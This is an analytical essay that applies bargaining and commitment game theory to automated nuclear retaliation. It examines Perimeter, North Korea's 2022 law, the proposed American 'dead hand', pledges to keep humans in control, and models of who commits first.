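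The agenda focuses on another kind of conditional agreement, called a safe Pareto improvement. The parties change how they bargain so that all of them end up better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, they might make conflict less destructive but commit to bargaining as if it were as destructive as before. They do not have to agree on what division is fair.

In the two-sided game, suppose A and B reduced the loss from a clash from 10 to 1 but still stood firm only 1 time in 21. Each would then expect about 0.497 instead of 0.476. The gain is small because clashes were already rare. It also depends on both states keeping their agreement to stand firm so rarely, since either could now get about 0.9 by standing firm every time while the other kept to it.

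The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to join such an arrangement only if joining does not encourage the other side to demand more, but it treats the exact condition as an open question. It also warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might rule out these arrangements by making other commitments too early. A and B would have the same problem if they activated simple, irrevocable rules and only later thought of a less destructive way to settle their dispute.

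### The case for an American "dead hand"

The best-known recent American proposal for automated retaliation is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). It is motivated by the concern that American leaders may have too little time to respond to a nuclear attack, and has little to do with winning a race to commit. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles later cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin cite an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and also worry about stealthy cruise missiles that radar may not detect.

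They propose that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fit it, and direct American forces to carry it out. They distinguish this from Perimeter, the Soviet system they describe as a "dead man" switch, because the American system would itself assess the incoming attack and would not have to wait until the country's leaders were dead or unreachable.

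They also consider three alternatives: building forces that could better survive a first strike, attacking first when intelligence shows that an enemy is about to attack, and placing American weapons close enough to threaten opponents with equally short warning. They accept that AI has many failures and that all the options are risky, but argue that the existing plans for new missiles and bombers do not solve the problem of time.

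In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) denies that the problem has become much worse. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower on a long flight, which gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not an inland command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could reach Washington with little warning, but that danger has existed for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia wants these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

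He also doubts that a machine would cope with the information available in a war. Before a crisis, an enemy would try to feed false data to American sensors. During a war, it might destroy the sensors and the networks that connect them. Lowther and McGiffin mention an AI that mastered the board game Go, but O'Brien replies that a Go player can always see where the pieces are. In Field's article, Horowitz raises the related concern that designers would have to train an early-warning algorithm entirely on simulated attacks, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another that could do the same.

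The critics' other main argument is that the United States does not need to respond within minutes. Horowitz notes that a country can tolerate less warning time if its forces are sure to survive and retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin object that a country can launch a second strike only after suffering a first. But a machine that retaliates faster does not stop the incoming missiles either. It deters the first strike only if the attacker would otherwise have expected to escape retaliation.

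The deterrence threshold was about 9 percent for a rival that risked 10 to gain 1, but it would be 50 percent for a rival that valued a successful first strike as much as it feared retaliation. Against that second rival, a machine would matter if the chance that American leaders could respond had fallen below 50 percent. Submarines at sea should keep that chance well above 50 percent, provided that someone can give them orders or already has.

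O'Brien therefore recommends cheaper ways to keep leaders in control, such as mobile command posts, backup communications, letters of last resort for submarines and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Most writers on the subject seem to share the critics' caution. Lin (2025) used a chatbot to search for works since 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons and found that, outside the American military, the prevailing view of AI in nuclear weapons systems was negative. The search is a rough measure of opinion and provides little evidence about whether the critics are right.

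Lowther and McGiffin returned to the proposal five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They now require several differently designed algorithms to agree before the system passes on an assessment. If they disagree, a person has to step in. This should reduce false alarms, but less so if all the algorithms rely on the same damaged or deceived sensors. Disagreement is also most likely when data are missing, so an attack on the sensors could return the decision to a human with only minutes left.

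The newer design has a manual mode, in which the president still decides, and an automatic mode, in which the machine can launch a response the president selected in advance. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary so. If the president can switch back, the system can help ensure retaliation after a surprise attack, but it does less to commit the United States to holding firm in a dispute it would rather concede.

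Such a switch would also speed up any race. If both states had already built their systems and each expected to take about a day to activate its rule once a crisis began, the race model would apply with days instead of years. For rules covering the same disputed object, the limit on the delay would fall from 18 days to about 70 minutes.

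## What rivals did in the recorded cases

No government has publicly confirmed giving a machine the final decision to launch nuclear weapons, so no recorded case matches the deterrence game exactly. The closest cases are the Soviet system Perimeter and North Korea's 2022 law ordering automatic nuclear strikes. A Russian official's reference to Perimeter in 2025 drew an American reply. A rival's behaviour in these cases is evidence about automated retaliation only if the rival knew of the rule and would have acted differently without it.

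### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation. Engineers began work on Perimeter in the 1970s, tested the complete system in November 1984 and put it on duty the following year.

Former Soviet officers have described how the system worked. In a crisis, the General Staff would switch it on. Its sensors would look for flashes, shock waves, radiation and other signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

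Perimeter automated the detection of an attack, the transfer of authority and the transmission of the order, but a person still had to fire the command rockets. Former officers have said that the Soviet leadership considered and rejected a version without the crew.

Some descriptions of Perimeter leave out its crew. In *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, the South Korean defence analyst Lee Sangkyu writes that Perimeter launches a command missile automatically once an American strike has disabled Russia's command system. The crew matters because its members might have seen no point in retaliating, just as a submarine commander might on opening a letter of last resort.

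The United States could not respond to Perimeter during the Cold War because the Soviet Union never announced it. The public learned of it only in October 1993, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it in the *New York Times*. Former senior American officials later said they had never heard of it.

Such secrecy makes little sense if the main purpose was to deter Washington. Former Soviet officers have given two reasons for it. One was the fear that the United States would find a way to disable the system, and the other was that Perimeter was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who receives a doubtful warning of attack may want to launch at once, because waiting could mean losing the ability to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait to see whether the attack was real. Automated retaliation can help a state in this way even if its rival doesn't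 know about it.

American inaction before 1993 is therefore no evidence of how a state responds to a rule it knows about. The United States took no visible countermeasure after 1993 either, but by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the American and Russian governments were working together to dismantle weapons. Washington had also long assumed that Moscow would retaliate for a nuclear attack. Suppose, for illustration, that American leaders put the chance of retaliation at 90 percent and that learning of Perimeter raised it to 99 percent. Even a rival that valued a successful first strike as much as it feared retaliation would hold back at any chance above 50 percent, so the news would not have changed the decision.

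### The text of North Korea's rule

North Korea set out its rule in a law on nuclear forces, which its parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, adopted on 8 September 2022 to replace one from 2013. State media published the text, so South Korea and the United States learned of the rule as it took effect and had no chance to respond beforehand.

Article 3 of the law gives Kim Jong Un, as president of State Affairs, sole command of the nuclear forces and sets up a command organisation, whose members he appoints, to assist him. Under the article, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers the command and control system. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* adds that the strike is to follow an "operation plan decided in advance".

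The trigger is vague. The clause does not mention Kim's death, although killing the only person with authority to launch would presumably endanger the command system. It also does not specify how much danger to that system would trigger retaliation. During a conventional war, South Korea might bomb a communications centre without knowing whether North Korea used it for nuclear orders.

The automatic clause is also narrower than the rest of the law. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists five situations in which the law permits nuclear use:

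- an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, whether under way or imminent
- an actual or imminent attack on the leadership or the nuclear command, even without nuclear weapons
- an actual or imminent lethal attack on important strategic targets
- a military need to stop a war from expanding or to seize the initiative
- a catastrophic crisis that threatens the state or its people

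In these situations Kim may use nuclear weapons but does not have to. Only the clause about the command system is worded as an instruction to retaliate.

In May 2026, many press reports gave the impression that North Korea had just written this instruction into its constitution. The Supreme People's Assembly had amended the constitution in March, and South Korea's unification ministry released a text in early May. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* reported that the constitution orders an automatic strike if Kim is killed or incapacitated, and quoted a "revised Article 3". The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* attributed the same words to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, but quoted an expert who placed the policy in the constitution. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* combined the constitution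 and the law in its headline but distinguished them in the article.

The clause about automatic strikes belongs to the 2022 law, and matches its text almost word for word, as state media published it at the time. Article 3 of the constitution defines who is a citizen, according to the translation in *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)* (Pyongyang Examiner, 2026).

Article 89 of North Korea's constitution gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim, and allows him to delegate authority over their use to the state nuclear command organisation. The article contains no instruction to launch automatically. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) translates it in full.

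North Korea published its own version of the revised constitution on the state website Naenara in November 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* dates this to Wednesday, 11 November, while Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (2026) dates it to the day before. JoongAng and The Korea Times' *North Korea posts revised constitution online on propaganda website* (2026) both found the text largely the same as the one Seoul had released, including the provisions on command and delegation. The differences they list concern the Cabinet and the election of lay judges. Neither newspaper reports a clause on automatic strikes.

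The clause is therefore in the nuclear law, and it was more than three years old when the May 2026 reports appeared. Anyone who dates it to 2026 will wrongly conclude that South Korean and American policies from before the amendment had nothing to do with the rule.

### Standing orders or a machine

No public evidence shows that a machine would carry out the strike. "Automatically" could also describe soldiers following a prepared plan without waiting for new orders.

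38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) draws on a study finished a month before the law. It compares five ways North Korea might control its weapons if Kim could no longer give orders, and all five rely on people.

| Arrangement | Who acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Commanders carry out an order Kim prepared in advance | Allows little flexibility and gives enemies a reason to target Kim |
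| Devolution | A named successor decides | The successor might not retaliate, or might challenge Kim's rule |
| Delegation | Officers settle the details of a launch Kim has already ordered | Kim may die before giving the order, or give it too soon |
| Pre-delegation | Officers may launch under set conditions if they lose contact with Kim | Raises the risk of a mistaken launch |
| Hybrid | Officers receive authority over some weapons, such as short-range missiles | Keeps the risks of delegation, but in fewer units |

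The analysts thought the law came closest to the automatic arrangement. They agreed that its wording recalls Perimeter, but noted that the command organisation is meant to assist Kim at every stage from decision to execution. They expected a prepared order to fire available weapons, with launch sites and targets chosen in advance, without surviving leaders reviewing it.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment also expected people to carry out the plan. He suggested in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N Korea nuclear law* that a senior party official might confirm Kim's death and so release the weapons.

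Lee Sangkyu disagrees, arguing in his APLN commentary that reading delegation into the clause goes too far and that the system is more likely to resemble Perimeter. But he says this depends on North Korea's level of technology, and his expectation that it will try to build such a system in the long term is a forecast, not evidence that one exists. He also describes North Korea's early-warning system as weak, which counts against his interpretation, at least for now, because a machine that had to recognise an attack would need good sensors.

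Analysts disagree about whether the power to delegate, added in 2026, is new. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says Article 89 very likely only makes public what North Korea already planned to do, and traces delegation to the 2022 law. The Institute for the Study of War says the provision is the first time North Korea has mentioned delegating nuclear authority, and suggests that Kim may want mobile missiles in remote areas to stay usable if they lose contact with him. The 38 North study from 2022 found nothing in the law about passing launch authority to a successor, which supports the institute's view of the public texts, though the secret plans may have differed.

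Delegation makes it more likely that someone can launch after Kim's death, but that person can also refuse. In an invented example, a prepared order reaches the missile units 50 percent of the time and commanders obey it in 90 percent of those cases, so the chance of retaliation is 45 percent. If Kim delegates instead, someone is able to launch 80 percent of the time but willing to in only 60 percent of those cases, so the chance is 48 percent and an enemy would see almost the same risk.

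The North Korean rule also binds Kim much less than the rule in the deterrence game binds A, because he can cancel the plan or change the law while he is alive and in contact with his forces. The rule's main use is to make retaliation possible after he has lost control, so it deters attacks on Kim more than it helps him in other disputes.

### South Korea and the United States before the law

In the deterrence game, A announces a rule and B responds, but South Korea, which is in B's position, was planning for an early strike before North Korea passed its law. It began developing Kill Chain about ten years earlier. Kill Chain is a plan to strike North Korean missiles, and possibly senior leaders, if an attack appears imminent. A companion plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, targets the North's leadership and main military facilities.

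According to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, cited by The Business Standard, the Trump administration also reviewed and updated plans to strike the North Korean leadership during the tensions of 2017, while publicly denying that it intended even a limited attack. Yoon Suk-yeol, who became South Korea's president in May 2022, gave Kill Chain new emphasis and spent heavily on stealth fighters and submarine-launched missiles for it.

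Kim named Kill Chain in his speech on the law and said that it justified his nuclear programme. This is good evidence that fear of an early strike contributed to the rule. But Kill Chain predated the law, so South Korea's later behaviour is harder to interpret, because any military preparation after September 2022 might be a continuation of earlier work.

### What the two allies did afterwards

Neither South Korea nor the United States yielded in public. South Korea's defence ministry warned that if the North tried to use nuclear weapons, its regime would enter a "path of self-destruction", Radio Free Asia (2022) reported. The White House said its policy of seeking denuclearisation had not changed. In October 2022, the United States declared in its nuclear posture review that Kim's regime could not use nuclear weapons and survive.

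In April 2023, Yoon Suk Yeol and Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration, which created a Nuclear Consultative Group to give South Korea a larger role in discussing American nuclear plans. South Korea also reaffirmed its promise not to build nuclear weapons. In October 2024, it opened a strategic command to run its most important conventional weapons, including those for Kill Chain.

South Korea thus kept Kill Chain, its plan for an early strike, despite the clause, but neither ally carried out such a strike. The clause may still have deterred them, since a state can keep such a plan and be deterred from using it most of the time.

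Suppose a nuclear attack would do South Korea 10 units of harm, whoever started the war. Let *w* be the chance that North Korea is about to attack anyway, and *r* the chance that a strike on its command system would fail to stop retaliation. The average harm is then 10*w* from waiting and 10*r* from striking, so South Korea does better to strike only when *w* is greater than *r*.

| Situation | *w* | *r* | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking |
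|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, without the clause | 1 percent | 50 percent | 0.1 | 5 |
| Calm, with the clause | 1 percent | 70 percent | 0.1 | 7 |
| Attack looks imminent, without the clause | 80 percent | 50 percent | 8 | 5 |
| Attack looks imminent, with the clause | 80 percent | 70 percent | 8 | 7 |

In these invented cases, the clause never changes South Korea's choice. South Korea waits in calm times even without the clause, and strikes despite it when an attack looks imminent. The clause would matter only if *w* were between 50 and 70 percent. Rob York of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, thought the law would discourage any future idea of a limited "bloody nose" strike. That is plausible if someone in Washington believed such a strike carried little risk of retaliation, since the clause could then raise *r* considerably.

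In APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, the South Korean diplomat and scholar Jun Bong-geun warns that each Korea now has a doctrine of striking first when an attack seems imminent, which makes nuclear use by accident or misjudgement more likely. A South Korean attack on missile launchers might also damage the North's command system and so trigger automatic retaliation. South Korea's leaders can still decide against using Kill Chain, so the two sides' commitments are not strictly incompatible.

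### Would Seoul build its own weapons?

According to Jun, South Koreans also debated building their own nuclear weapons, bringing back American tactical ones, adopting a sharing arrangement like NATO's, and acquiring the ability to build a bomb quickly. He attributes the debate to the law's aggressive doctrine, North Korea's growing arsenal, and its frequent missile tests. None of the options he lists would copy North Korea's use of an automated rule.

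The debate has continued, but for reasons less related to automation. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026), South Korea's conservative opposition was discussing an independent nuclear force because it feared that the United States would accept North Korea as a nuclear state. Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, calls for closer nuclear sharing with the United States and estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 weapons and can make material for 7 to 18 more each year. That growth would worry Seoul even if Kim had never mentioned automatic strikes.

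The alliance measures of 2023 and 2024 cannot show how much the clause contributed, because the weapons, the missile tests and the legal changes all came at around the same time. A useful test would compare South Korean policy towards two equally armed North Koreas, only one of which had the clause, but no such comparison exists.

### Diplomacy under the same rule

South Korean policy changed direction when Lee Jae Myung became president in June 2025. He removed propaganda loudspeakers from the border, withdrew troops from guard posts and suggested restoring a no-fly zone. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Lee also called for negotiations on a "peace regime" to replace the 1953 armistice.

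South Korea's change of government explains Lee's concessions better than the law does. Yoon had faced the same law for more than two years and chosen the opposite policy. Lee's steps also gave North Korea little that it had demanded, and Kim told a party congress in February 2026 that he had "absolutely no business dealing with South Korea".

American diplomacy is equally hard to link to the rule. By August 2026 there was talk of another meeting between Donald Trump and Kim, but Washington had not officially dropped its demand for denuclearisation. Trump had already met Kim in 2018 and 2019, before the law existed.

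### The comparison with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. North Korea amended its constitution less than a month later. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, called Iran "the wake-up call" in remarks published by The News International. NPR's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026) reports that some experts thought the attack would also make Kim demand more before talking to Washington.

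Given the timing, Lankov's explanation is plausible for the new emphasis on nuclear command, but it cannot account for the automatic clause, which dates from 2022. In 38 North's view, the text released in May combines amendments from several sessions since 2021, so officials may have drafted Article 89 before the attack.

Comparing Iran with North Korea cannot show that the clause made a difference. The United States attacked the leader of Iran, which had no such clause, and did not attack the leader of North Korea, which had one. But North Korea also has nuclear weapons, which Iran did not, as well as artillery within range of Seoul and a treaty with China. It had also avoided an American attack for decades before it adopted the clause in 2022.

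The Institute for the Study of War warns that a more secure nuclear command could instead embolden North Korea to provoke the South. In September 2026, a landmine wounded three South Korean soldiers in the demilitarised zone. An investigation concluded that the mine was North Korean, which Pyongyang denied. The incident is weak evidence for the warning, because a similar blast wounded two South Korean soldiers in 2015, seven years before the law.

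### The "Dead Hand" remark of 2025

Russia has never publicly explained in what form Perimeter survives. In 2011 the commander of its missile forces said the system still existed. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, brought it up on 31 July 2025 during a public quarrel with Trump over the war in Ukraine. He told Trump to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand", as Perimeter is often called, could be.

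Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions" because of Medvedev's statements. He did not say where they were going or whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin played down the announcement and noted that American submarines were always on duty. Two weeks later, Trump met Vladimir Putin in Alaska.

Trump showed force instead of yielding, but this is weak evidence of how a rival responds to a threat of automated retaliation. Medvedev announced no new rule, trigger or change in Russia's readiness. Americans had known about Perimeter for more than thirty years, so he gave Washington no reason to think retaliation more likely. He also didn't ask for a particular concession that Trump could have made or refused.

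Trump may have been responding to something other than automation. Earlier that week, Medvedev had warned that each new American ultimatum to Russia was a step towards war. Trump was also pressing Moscow to end the fighting in Ukraine and had reason to appear firm. If he would have made the same announcement after any nuclear insult, it is not evidence of how a rival responds to automation.

The government could also have made the announcement without moving either submarine, because submarines move secretly and outsiders could not check. If a government had moved forces at visible expense after learning of a new automated system, that would be much better evidence that the system had changed the government's plans.

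### States that promise human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping people in charge of the actions needed to inform and carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed to keep people in charge of the decision itself. The American defence authorisation act signed the following month made it national policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

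The American statute is the firmest of these pledges. It has no expiry date, and a president cannot repeal it alone, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty for breaking it. The statute would be hard to reconcile with the automatic mode of the proposed American "dead hand".

The other pledges are easier to abandon. Biden's statement with Xi was not a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. The 2022 commitment was also a declaration of policy, which later governments can change. None of the pledges provides for inspections, and the fact that a government has not withdrawn its pledge does not show that its military planners still follow it.

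The pledges also allow arrangements in which the people involved may have little real choice. Perimeter, as former officers describe it, relied on a person to fire the command rockets, and North Korea's arrangement would rely on a commander to follow a prepared order. A state could build either one and claim to have kept human control.

The pledges show that at least some rivals of Russia and North Korea have publicly rejected full automation, even though they knew of Perimeter and, by 2024, of North Korea's law. This is some evidence against the idea that one state's automation quickly forces others to copy it, but it is limited because the United States, Britain and France all have submarines that could retaliate after a first strike, and so have less need for automated retaliation. They may also distrust AI with such decisions. A state whose leaders and weapons were easier to destroy might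 choose differently.

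## Whether committing first pays once the rival's responses are counted

A cannot reliably estimate from the recorded cases how its rival, B, will respond. Before it starts building, A can still work out how much risk it should accept by considering B's possible responses and reasoning back to its own first decision.

Suppose that B, once it learns of the project, does one of two things. It waits and then yields, which gives A 1, or it goes to war before activation, which gives A −10. If A puts the chance of an early strike at *s*, starting gives A, on average,

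(1 − *s*) × 1 − *s* × 10 = 1 − 11*s*.

Whether A gains by starting the project depends on what it would get otherwise. In the deterrence game, A would concede and get 0, so it does better by starting if *s* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. In the two-sided game, where both states claim the island and neither can bind itself, A could expect 10/21, so it does better by starting only if *s* is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. A state that can tolerate its present situation should therefore accept only about half as much risk as one that expects to lose the island anyway.

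Both limits assume that A keeps the whole object when B yields. If B can take a share *k* too small to trigger retaliation, A keeps 1 − *k*, and the limits become (1 − *k*)/(11 − *k*) and (11/21 − *k*)/(11 − *k*).

| Share B takes below the trigger | Highest acceptable chance of an early strike if A would otherwise concede | The same if A would otherwise expect 10/21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 percent | 4.8 percent |
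| 0.1 | 8.3 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 0.3 | 6.5 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 0.5 | 4.8 percent | 0.2 percent |

If *k* is above 11/21 (about 0.52), a state that could otherwise expect 10/21 should not start, even if it is certain that B will never strike.

Quiet sabotage also lowers the limits, although it harms A far less than war would. If B has an even chance of destroying the system and returning A to where it would have been without it, A's expected gain from the system halves while its loss from war stays the same. If nothing is lost below the trigger, the limits fall to about 4.5 and 2.4 percent.

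The project can also end in war through a clash with a rule of B's or a mistaken launch. If A puts the chance of each at 2 percent and the chance of an early strike at 3 percent, the total risk of war is 7 percent. That risk is acceptable to a state that would otherwise concede everything, unless B can also take 0.3 without reaching the trigger. A's intelligence agencies could hardly tell a 5 percent chance of war from a 9 percent one, so the formula is more useful for identifying what makes starting less attractive than for deciding a close case.

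### When it is better to follow

A gains from going first only if B's best response to firmness is to give way. Economists have studied when this holds, mostly in markets with two competing firms. *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) uses a market in which the price is 30 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. If both firms choose output at the same time, each makes 8 units and earns 64 (the Cournot outcome). If one firm commits to 12 units and the other sees this, the follower's best response is to make only 6. The leader then earns 72 and the follower 36.

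Competition over prices works differently. Suppose two firms have similar products and no costs, and each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they choose at the same time, both charge 4. If one firm commits first, its best price is about 4.29, and the follower then undercuts it slightly by charging about 4.07.

| | Both choose at once | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
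| Profit when firms choose output | 64 each | 72 | 36 |
| Profit when firms choose prices (invented example) | 32 each | 32.1 | 33.2 |

The economist Esther Gal-Or explained this difference in 1985. When two similar firms compete, the leader earns more if the follower responds to a higher choice with a lower one, as with output, and the follower earns more if it responds with a higher one, as with prices. Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proves that under fairly general conditions the follower does either better than the leader or worse than it would have if both had chosen at once. An earlier version, von Stengel (2003), suggests that this makes the order of moves hard to settle, because either both players want to go first or both want to go second.

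A dispute over an island resembles the output example as long as B gives way when A stands firm. Levels of military alert may be more like prices, since a state often raises its own alert level when it sees its rival's forces go on alert. In the price example, the leader gains only by competing less aggressively than it otherwise would. If B responds to A's automation by making its own forces quicker to fire, A has committed to toughness in a situation where it would have gained by committing to restraint.

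### Who leads when both can choose

The Stackelberg model fixes the order in which the firms move. In a 1990 model by the economists Hamilton and Slutsky, the firms choose the order themselves. Each firm can commit to an output in the first period, without knowing what the other is doing, or wait until the second period and see whether the other has committed.

The model has three equilibria in which neither firm chooses at random. In two of them, one firm leads with 12 units while the other waits, and in the third, both commit to 8 at once. Hamilton and Slutsky discard the third because a firm never does worse by waiting than by committing to 8. The result is the same if the other firm waits or commits to 8, and if the other firm commits to any other quantity, the firm that waited can adjust.

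Two equilibria remain, and the model does not determine which firm leads. If both try to lead, they produce 24 units in total, the price falls to cost and they earn nothing. Each firm therefore faces much the same choice as a state deciding whether to race. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996) point out in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* that Schelling had already seen that a player might decide against committing for fear that its opponent was committing too, but he did not solve the game.

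Van Damme and Hurkens work out which firm leads when the two have different costs. They use risk dominance, the idea that players who are unsure which equilibrium to expect will settle on the less risky one. Suppose one firm's unit cost is 6 and the other's is 10. Their formulas imply that the lower-cost firm gains about 10.9 by leading instead of having both wait, while the higher-cost firm gains only about 3.6. If each firm can only commit to its leader's output or wait, the lower-cost firm should commit if it thinks the chance that the other will commit is below 23 percent. For the higher-cost firm the limit is about 12 percent, so risk dominance selects the lower-cost firm as leader. They prove that this also holds when the firms can choose any output.

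The same comparison works for states. If A lost only 5 from a clash in the two-sided game but B still lost 10, A could commit if the chance of a clash was at most 9 percent, and B if it was at most about 5 percent. The state with less to lose from war would be more likely to commit first, even if it valued the island no more than its rival did.

This prediction depends on how many chances the firms have to commit. Van Damme and Hurkens find that if the firms had one more chance beforehand, the firm with lower costs would wait, confident of leading later, and the firm with higher costs would commit at once to prevent that. Another extra round would reverse the result again. They take this to suggest that a model with fixed rounds represents commitment badly. States have no agreed rounds, and a state that expects to lose a later race has reason to start early.

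### The weaker side in a contest

The weaker side may also move first in a contest, where both sides spend effort to win a prize and neither gets its effort back. Military build-ups are somewhat like this. Baik and Shogren (2008), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, a comment first published in 1992, define the favourite as the player with more than an even chance of winning when both choose their effort at the same time, and the other as the underdog.

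The example below uses invented numbers. The prize is worth 2 to the favourite and 1 to the underdog, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

| Who moves first | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Favourite gets | Underdog gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Favourite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Underdog | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

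A favourite that moves first puts in so much effort that the underdog gives up. If the underdog moves first, it puts in little effort, which lets the favourite do the same, and both are better off than if they had chosen at the same time. When the players first announce when they will move, the underdog chooses to go early and the favourite chooses to wait. Baik and Shogren and, independently, Wolfgang Leininger reached this result in the early 1990s. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) restates Leininger's finding that total effort is also lower than when both choose at the same time. In its example, total effort falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

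This is a poor argument for automated retaliation because the underdog moves first by committing to do less than it otherwise would, while an automated rule commits A to do more. A weak state could follow the underdog's example by visibly limiting its forces, but only if its rival would then relax instead of taking advantage.

The result also depends on the prize keeping its value. *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) examines contests in which effort damages the prize, as fighting over an island would. The players may then choose to move at the same time, the favourite can be the one who moves first, and the game may have several equilibria. If the only drawback of effort is that it damages the prize, an equilibrium in which one player moves first is never unique.

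### Visible actions and random ones

In some games a visible commitment only helps the other side. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so whoever has to show first loses.

A would be in this position if the island had two harbours and A's automated guns could cover only one. A gets 1 if it covers the harbour where B lands and −1 if it doesn't. If the guns always cover the northern harbour and B knows it, B lands in the south and A gets −1. If the machine instead picks a harbour at random just before each landing, with equal probability, A gets 0 on average wherever B lands. This holds even if B knows the odds, as long as B doesn't find out which harbour the machine picked before choosing where to land.

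Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, show that this protection extends to any finite two-player game. Comparing the full sets of equilibrium payoffs, a leader who commits to playing each action with a set probability does at least as well as if both players chose at once. A leader who commits to a fixed rule has no such guarantee. In matching pennies, the leader who commits to probabilities does exactly as well as under simultaneous choice, so the commitment avoids a loss but brings no gain.

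Retaliating only some of the time can also limit the damage if A has misjudged its rival. Against an undeterrable rival, A loses an average of 1 with a machine that retaliates one time in ten, compared with 10 with a machine that always retaliates. If *u* is again the share of undeterrable rivals, A gets 1 − 2*u* on average instead of 1 − 11*u*. A therefore gains on average as long as fewer than one rival in two is undeterrable, whereas with certain retaliation the limit is one in eleven.

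A machine that fires only one time in ten would do little to prevent an early strike, because if B expects to yield, it loses the island just as surely as it would to a machine that always fires. B would also have to believe the odds, and demonstrating them would take many tests, whereas a single test could show that a machine fires.

### Which states have most reason to start

Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike to be the most willing to tolerate the risks of automation. The decision formula supports this. If A expects *b* without the rule, and B can take nothing below the trigger, A does better by starting when *s*, the chance of an early strike, is below (1 − *b*)/11. If A sees a one in ten chance of a disarming attack, which it values at −10, and expects 0 from the dispute otherwise, *b* is −1. If the rule would remove that danger,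 A could accept up to an 18 percent chance of an early strike.

The same weakness gives such a state's rival the best reason to strike early, so that weakness raises *s* as well as A's limit. Automation may still be worthwhile, but A's fear of a first strike is not enough to show that it is.

Horowitz and colleagues note that states may also automate, or threaten to, because they hope to gain an advantage through coercion. A state with secure forces that already gets half the fishing catch has a *b* of 0.5, so it should accept only about a 4.5 percent chance of war to obtain the rest. But a rival has little hope of disarming such a state, so *s* may be small. The state can also try a bluff first, since it does not need the machine to survive.

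Horowitz and colleagues mention that a government that fears its own officers might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. The government would gain this control even if B refused every demand, so the prospect of refusal would do little to discourage it from automating.

### An offer not to automate

A might do better to offer to stop the project in return for restraint. With a 5 percent chance of an early strike, starting the project is worth 0.45 to A, so A would prefer any settlement that gave it more than 0.45 of the object. If B expected to yield, it would gain from any share, so an even split would suit both. If A were certain that B would not strike, starting would be worth 1 and A would have no reason to offer anything.

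Once A had scrapped the system, though, B could take the whole island and A would concede. A would therefore have to suspend the project and keep the ability to finish it. In the fishing example, where next year counts for 0.9 of this year, half the catch for ever is worth 5 to B. If B broke the agreement, it could take everything until A finished the system and activated the rule, and would get nothing afterwards. That is worth 1 to B if A needs one year and about 2.7 if A needs three. B would do better to break the agreement only if A needed about seven years or more.

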